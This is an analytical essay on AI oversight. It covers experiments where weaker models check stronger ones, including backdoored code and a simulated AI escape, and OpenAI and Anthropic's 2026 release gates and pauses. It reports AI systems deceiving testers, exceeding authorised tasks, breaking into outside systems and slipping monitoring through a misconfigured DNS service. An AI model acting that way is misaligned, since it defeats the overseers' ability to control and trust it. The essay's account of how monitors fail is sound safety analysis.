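Institutional review has weaknesses too. Officials under pressure to adopt a system may approve it as carelessly as a tired developer approves a command, and a review before adoption can miss problems that appear later. The Pentagon's senior review is in some ways the closest of the three instruments to Green's remedy, since officials must justify an autonomous weapon before anyone fields it. However, it lacks public approval, which is difficult for weapons because their details are secret. For a private bank, a financial regulator would have to give approval in place of the voters.

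Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a person to be present but don't require any evidence of what that person achieves. The bank could answer it with a fairly cheap test before it uses the agent. It could give its loan officers 100 old applications from people who repaid their loans, each with a mistaken recommendation to reject, mixed in with ordinary cases. If the officers overturn only 15 of those 100 recommendations, the bank should not count their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the agent, give the officers better information, or stop letting the agent recommend rejections.

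## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they check

An overseer that is less capable than the system often has no answer key to check the system's work against. To study this problem, researchers have weaker AI models check stronger ones on tasks to which the researchers know the answers. They can then measure how oversight changes with the capability gap, which is how much more capable the system is than its overseer.

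A wider capability gap between the overseer and the system makes each action harder to judge. More capable systems can also do more work, so the overseer has more actions to judge. It helps to treat these two problems separately, because some ways of handling more actions make each one harder to judge.

### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the first problem with four games. In each, a language model called the Guard tries to stop another, called the Houdini, from getting something past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains points by beating others. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

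*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Every model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Engels and colleagues plotted skill in each game against this rating. They expected skill to stay flat among models too weak to play, then rise steadily, then level off once models play perfectly. The slope of the rising part measures how much general ability helps each side. If the Houdinis' line is steeper than the Guards', oversight gets worse even when both sides improve equally in general ability.

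The last column below gives the Guard's estimated chance of success against a Houdini that is 400 general points ahead.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden saboteur | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
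| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps the monitor, hardly helps the escaping AI | 9.4% |

These percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no Guard faced a Houdini rated more than 274 points higher. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and the slopes could differ for current ones.

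The reasons for the low scores also differ. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at escaping, so the 9.4% mostly reflects how hard the game is for the monitor. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it passed its normal tests but failed on one chosen input. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

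### Why debate came out ahead

Debate scores higher than the other games mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% at a gap of 400 points is barely better than chance.

Debate has one advantage in that stronger debaters did not mislead the judge more often. A more persuasive model arguing for the wrong answer also faces a more persuasive opponent. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, neither side's rating changed much.

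Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Their idea was that a flaw in a long argument can be easy to check once somebody else has pointed it out, even though it is hard to find. Suppose the joinery firm's assistant recommends a timber contract because it will save £3,000 a year. A second AI, instructed to argue against the contract, replies that the calculation leaves out a delivery charge on page 12. The owner can check this objection by reading page 12, without having to understand the whole calculation.

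In Overman and Bayati's summary of the theory, a judge with limited computing power could use debate between perfect players to settle far harder questions than the judge could answer alone. Real debaters are not perfect, and in 2024 experiments with weak models judging strong ones, debate stopped working when the gap in ability became too large. The method also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two copies of the same model might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some false answers may also be easier to argue for than the true ones.

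### Chains of overseers

Oversight of a much stronger system can also proceed in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in a game against a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. Suppose also that the system to be overseen has 800 more points of general ability than the first Guard.

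| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are much better than one, but ten are worse than four because each added step is another chance to fail. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would work best, but it would succeed only 1% of the time. Chains therefore help most in tasks that already favour the overseer. The percentages reported for the four games are already for the best number of steps, so adding more overseers would not raise them.

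Even a high chance that oversight succeeds can be too low if it has to succeed with every new model generation. If the chance is 90% for each generation, the chance of no failures falls below half after seven generations.

The largest weakness in this calculation is that it counts detecting a bad model as success. When a Guard spots a backdoor, this shows that the Houdini cannot be trusted, but the chain also needs a stronger model that can be trusted to do the next round of checking. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If every model in the chain learned from similar data, they may all miss the same kind of sabotage.

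The games also leave out false positives. Every program that reached the Guard in Backdoor Code contained a backdoor, so a Guard that flagged everything would have won every time. The Houdinis deceived because their prompts told them to, and their backdoors were often obvious to humans. No person acted as an overseer. The experiments give stronger evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task than they give for any particular success rate.

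### Judging work that is hard to check

Each of these games has a definite winner, but much of the work people want to give AI has no quick test of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines one example, proposals for AI safety research. If developers want AI to do this research, someone has to judge which projects are worth doing.

Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was very confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion, scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and every other model's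 result was within the range expected from guessing.

Even the experts were much less reliable on ordinary cases. They agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, when all judgements were counted regardless of confidence. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, which careful reading cannot settle.

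Nobody knows which projects would have succeeded, so a model that disagrees with the experts might be right. Some of the models' mistakes don't depend on who is right, though. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More effort helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, so both figures might rise with more time.

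Models show far better research judgement when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Across eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37 times). TASTE also tests research judgement, but it doesn't give models results they can use to correct their judgement.

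Other tests show a similar divide. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the evaluator METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) only partly fits this pattern. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers later published, and found that the models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

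Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can therefore train on them. So the gap between overseers and the systems they check is growing fastest where overseers have the most help. But current models are poor reviewers of work that software can't check, which is where people would most like an AI's help. MONA, which relies on an overseer to approve each step in advance, would have the same difficulty with this work.

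### More work than anyone can read

The second problem would exist even if every action were easy to judge. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

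Suppose the volume of AI work grew at the same rate, doubling every 3.6 months, while the hours available for review stayed fixed. The volume would double about 3.3 times a year, a roughly tenfold increase. Reviewers who can read everything today could read about 10% of the work after one year and 1% after two.

Missed harm would grow faster than the volume of work. Suppose a team of agents produces 100 pieces of work a week, one of them harmful, and the reviewers read everything and catch 80% of harmful pieces. They miss about one every five weeks. A year later, the agents produce 1,000 pieces a week, ten of them harmful, and the reviewers read a random 100. They catch an average of 0.8 harmful pieces a week and miss 9.2, 46 times as many as before. To keep misses constant, the share of harmful work would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 4,600.

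The growth rate in this example is an assumption, because METR measured the length of tasks that models can complete, not the volume of work people give them. Volume could grow more slowly, because customers have a limited number of useful tasks and have to pay for each one, or faster, because a company can run many agents at once. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its research organisation comes closer to measuring volume, but a single figure does not show a trend.

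The doubling time is fairly robust to uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put annual growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of period affects the doubling time more than uncertainty about task length does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, volume would roughly triple in a year and reviewers could still read about 30% of it.

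Measuring the systems also takes more human time as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Proofs, samples and plans

Software can do some of the checking. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if a far more capable system wrote it. This addresses both problems, since the checker needs no insight and does not get tired. People still have to confirm that the theorem matches what they meant. If the joinery firm had a proof that its software pays only approved suppliers, somebody would need to check that the proof defines "approved" as the firm intended.

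Most subjects are harder to check than mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. In one of its examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and an AI agent chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of the agent's did. If Peltz had reviewed the agent's list against his own judgement, he might have rejected the drugs that worked, whereas the laboratory results didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

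Partial automation only delays the point at which human reviewers fall behind. If software could reliably check 90% of the agents' work in the earlier example, reviewers could read all of the rest after a year of tenfold growth. After a second year, they could read only a tenth of what the software left unchecked, unless it could by then check 99% of the work. Reviewer models such as those in Claude Code and Codex can check any volume of actions, but they have the first problem, that the reviewer may be weaker than the agent.

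Random sampling scales better as agents produce more work. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen pieces and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pieces contain one, whether the agents produced 10,000 pieces or ten million. The same few days of review each month would show whether quality is slipping. But sampling doesn't stop harmful pieces that reviewers never check, so it suits work whose mistakes are small or reversible. It also works only if reviewers recognise mistakes when they see them and the agents can't tell which pieces will be checked.

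Reviewing plans instead of actions seems to fit METR's trend toward longer tasks especially well. If an agent moves from ten-hour tasks to hundred-hour ones, a person can still approve one plan per task, so the number of reviews need not grow. Users of Claude Code already engage with plans much more than with single commands. However, a plan is harder to judge than a single action, because the reviewer has to predict whether it will work before there are any results, which both models and people found difficult in TASTE. A plan for a hundred hours of work also leaves out more of what the agent will do.

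### Where oversight can keep pace

Oversight can keep up with a more capable system if checking a result takes much less ability than producing it, and if either checking takes almost no effort or only a sample of results needs checking.

| Kind of work | Can a weaker overseer judge it? | Can review keep up with volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, payments matched to bank records | Yes, using software | Yes, software can check everything |
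| Routine replies, edits to files with saved copies | Usually | Yes, by sampling and correcting mistakes |
| Laboratory experiments | Often only once results arrive | Often, because the experiments are slow |
| Choosing research directions or business strategy | Poorly | Only if decisions are few |

The third row is less obvious than the first two. Scientists complain that cells take time to grow, but the delay also limits how many experiments an agent can start in a week and gives people time to review each one before it runs. The delay helps only if someone uses it to review the experiments and can recognise a dangerous one.

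AI safety research is a difficult case because it can belong to the last row and still come in large volumes. A company's agents might produce thousands of research proposals and analyses a month, with no quick way to tell which are sound. Using more models to judge them would not help much if those models score near chance. The company could use the agents mainly for questions that an experiment can settle, as in TasteVal, and let people choose the research directions at whatever pace they can manage.

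The joinery firm's owner makes only a few strategic decisions a year, so has time to consider each one. If the assistant recommends opening a second workshop, the owner may be unable to tell whether its forecast is right, and will not find out for a year or two. A second AI could argue the opposite case and point to weak assumptions that the owner can check. The owner could also rent a small unit for six months before signing a ten-year lease, and judge the plan by actual sales instead of the forecast.

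## Reviewing whole models before use: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A company's agents take millions of actions, but the company decides only a few times a year whether to train or release a new model, so people can spend weeks on each decision. They can also stop a model that nobody should use, instead of trying to catch its harmful actions one at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, under rules they had written themselves.

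### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff, and release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the stages in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself, so it also relies on isolation and monitoring. Frontier training has no live internet access. A sandbox restricts the model, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and network controls isolate the whole cluster. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. The controls are this strict partly because researchers use models in larger groups than customers normally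 do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

The move to staff use greatly increases the risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages, source code and OpenAI's infrastructure. Reviewers first test whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replay past Codex sessions to see how it behaves. They also test how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, re-examines the alerts from staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

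OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains what could stop the release of a model. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each kind of risk except manipulation has tiers of capability, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it could not rule that out. OpenAI does not release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, but deciding what is acceptable takes judgement.

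A model in the second of three tiers for loss of control can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so good test results are weakest as evidence for the models that most need testing.

OpenAI also wants developers to write down their reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

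### Two pauses and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's first pause came in August, when it stopped some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. As background, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that a separate model, Astra, seemed close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked on safeguards.

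It also set time limits for dealing with alerts. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they have to pause the run.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Under the August rule, it should have stopped after about 45 minutes, unless staff had wrongly cleared the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated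 and blocked the route at two independent layers.

OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system runs on the computers that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function or the agent disobeys. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

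Those 35 seconds matter much less than the time people take to decide. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 7 actions in 35 seconds, but 1,800 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has removed this wait for one kind of alert. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, software stops the job and people investigate afterwards. This is a sensible default because stopping a job by mistake wastes some computing time, while a delay could let the agent into somebody else's server.

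### The model that failed its alignment tests

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

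This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's release gate works, because the company gave up a planned product as a result. The gate also caught the kind of fault that leads to overeager actions, which reviewers would otherwise have had to spot one at a time in customers' sessions. Outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed, or whether a slightly better score would have been enough to pass.

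On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released Astra that month. A threshold of this kind determines which protections a model needs, so a developer can still release a model with a very dangerous capability if it adds those protections. OpenAI can also change the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

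### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required specific safeguards for models that reached certain capability thresholds. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

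Anthropic had committed to holding the model back if the safeguards were not ready and, if necessary, pausing training. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision using written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and informed the board.

The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. The argument is reasonable if competitors would catch up and behave worse. But a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would set the developer back, and the revision allows Anthropic to treat that setback as a reason to continue.

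### The measures of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that companies must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed new laws and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company intends to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

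Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

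The table compares these measures with OpenAI's. For Anthropic, "management" is an inference from Amodei's statement that "we" decided.

| Gate | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Time | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use or release | A plan to move the model to the next stage | Management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Tests of alignment, misuse and monitoring | No fixed limit | The board, whose safety committee oversees these decisions |
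| OpenAI: training run | A monitoring alert | Staff, or software if the model reaches the internet | The model's actions and written reasoning | 30 minutes to clear an alert | Management |
| Anthropic: training delay | A higher standard for the next generation of models | Management | Progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks | The board |
| Anthropic: release pause | A new frontier model is ready for general release | Management | How well the filters stop misuse | Until the filters improve | The board |
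| Anthropic: research wait | A new model advances the frontier | Automatic under the company's rule | Tests and other uses of the model during the wait | 14 days | Management, which can end the experiment |

Everyone in the last column works for the company or sits on its board, which Amodei wants to change. The proposed law would let the government block both releases and internal training that present an unacceptable risk, and would initially set the research wait at 60 to 90 days.

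A short wait is better at exposing common faults than at ruling out rare disasters. Suppose staff run the new model 2,000 times a day on other work, and monitors notice every serious failure. If one run in 10,000 fails seriously, they have a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure in 14 days. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is under 3%, and even a 90-day wait would raise it only to about 16%.

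### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can now see more of the evidence. In October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, an outside evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

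In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if it held back a critical report until after a release.

Unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can order a bank to change, the evaluators cannot order changes, so their influence depends on whether managers, customers or lawmakers act on their reports. They can still check claims that nobody outside the companies could check before. For example, in a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone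 with access to the company's computing schedule could probably find out.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of Anthropic's measures. It estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

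The effect is so small mainly because other research continues. If Anthropic's researchers keep finding better training methods in smaller experiments, they can use those methods when pretraining starts in January and recover much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, assuming Anthropic applies it to every new AI system as AI speeds up its own development. It would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors.

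Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could be a real commercial sacrifice even if it does little to slow the field, because six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded.

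The estimate also leaves out the delay's main stated purpose, which is to secure Anthropic's computers. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to do this, the next model's weights will be harder to steal, whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate is more discouraging for alignment research, because the delay adds only a few days to the time available before those capabilities arrive.

Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research than use gates based on capabilities and safeguards. A cap would slow the research that continued during Anthropic's delay, and inspectors could check compliance against a number. Lifland also thinks that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

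### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. Signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

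Amodei's essay, published 12 days later, defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a leading company also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

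In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. OpenAI presented its August pause as evidence that it was pacing development, and estimated that the new monitoring and security would add 20% to the computation needed for parts of training.

The critics are right that Anthropic's current restraint is weaker than a binding commitment, because the company can end it at any time. But the old policy was also voluntary, as the February revision showed. The November measures are real restrictions, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic published the security and alignment standard that the next model must meet before January. METR's staff could then report whether the company had met it.

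### Can a gate make up for weak review of actions?

For ordinary mistakes, good screening of models before use can matter more than good review of their actions. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, propose a harmful one once in 10,000, and have a reviewer model that catches 83% of these, 17 harmful actions get through each day. If the company instead uses a model that proposes a harmful action once in 100,000, and inattentive people catch 13.6% of these, as Anthropic's testers did, about 9 get through.

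The company has to identify the better model, though. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful actions is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test actions without a harmful one, and the tests would have to resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks whose unwanted behaviour the company's tests had missed. Staff discovered the problem during limited, monitored use, and OpenAI suspended access. Some of the individual steps looked acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the sequence, which caught considerably more when the company replayed earlier cases. METR's measurements show tasks getting longer, so such gaps between tests and use are likely to become more common.

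The decision to release a model therefore depends partly on the review of its actions. OpenAI uses alerts raised while its staff use a model to decide whether the model is ready for customers, but a harmful action that nobody notices produces no alert. If a model took 50 harmful actions during staff use and reviewers noticed 13.6% of them, the people deciding on its release would see about 7. They might reasonably approve a model that they would have rejected if they had seen all 50.

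A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm done during training or testing, such as the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. OpenAI isolates models during research, and this is a good reason to do so.

Other actions are harmful only because of facts that no developer could test for. A developer can measure whether a model usually respects confidentiality, but only the joinery firm knows which drawings its architect supplied in confidence. The firm therefore still has to review any attempt to send those drawings, no matter how well the model did in the developer's tests.
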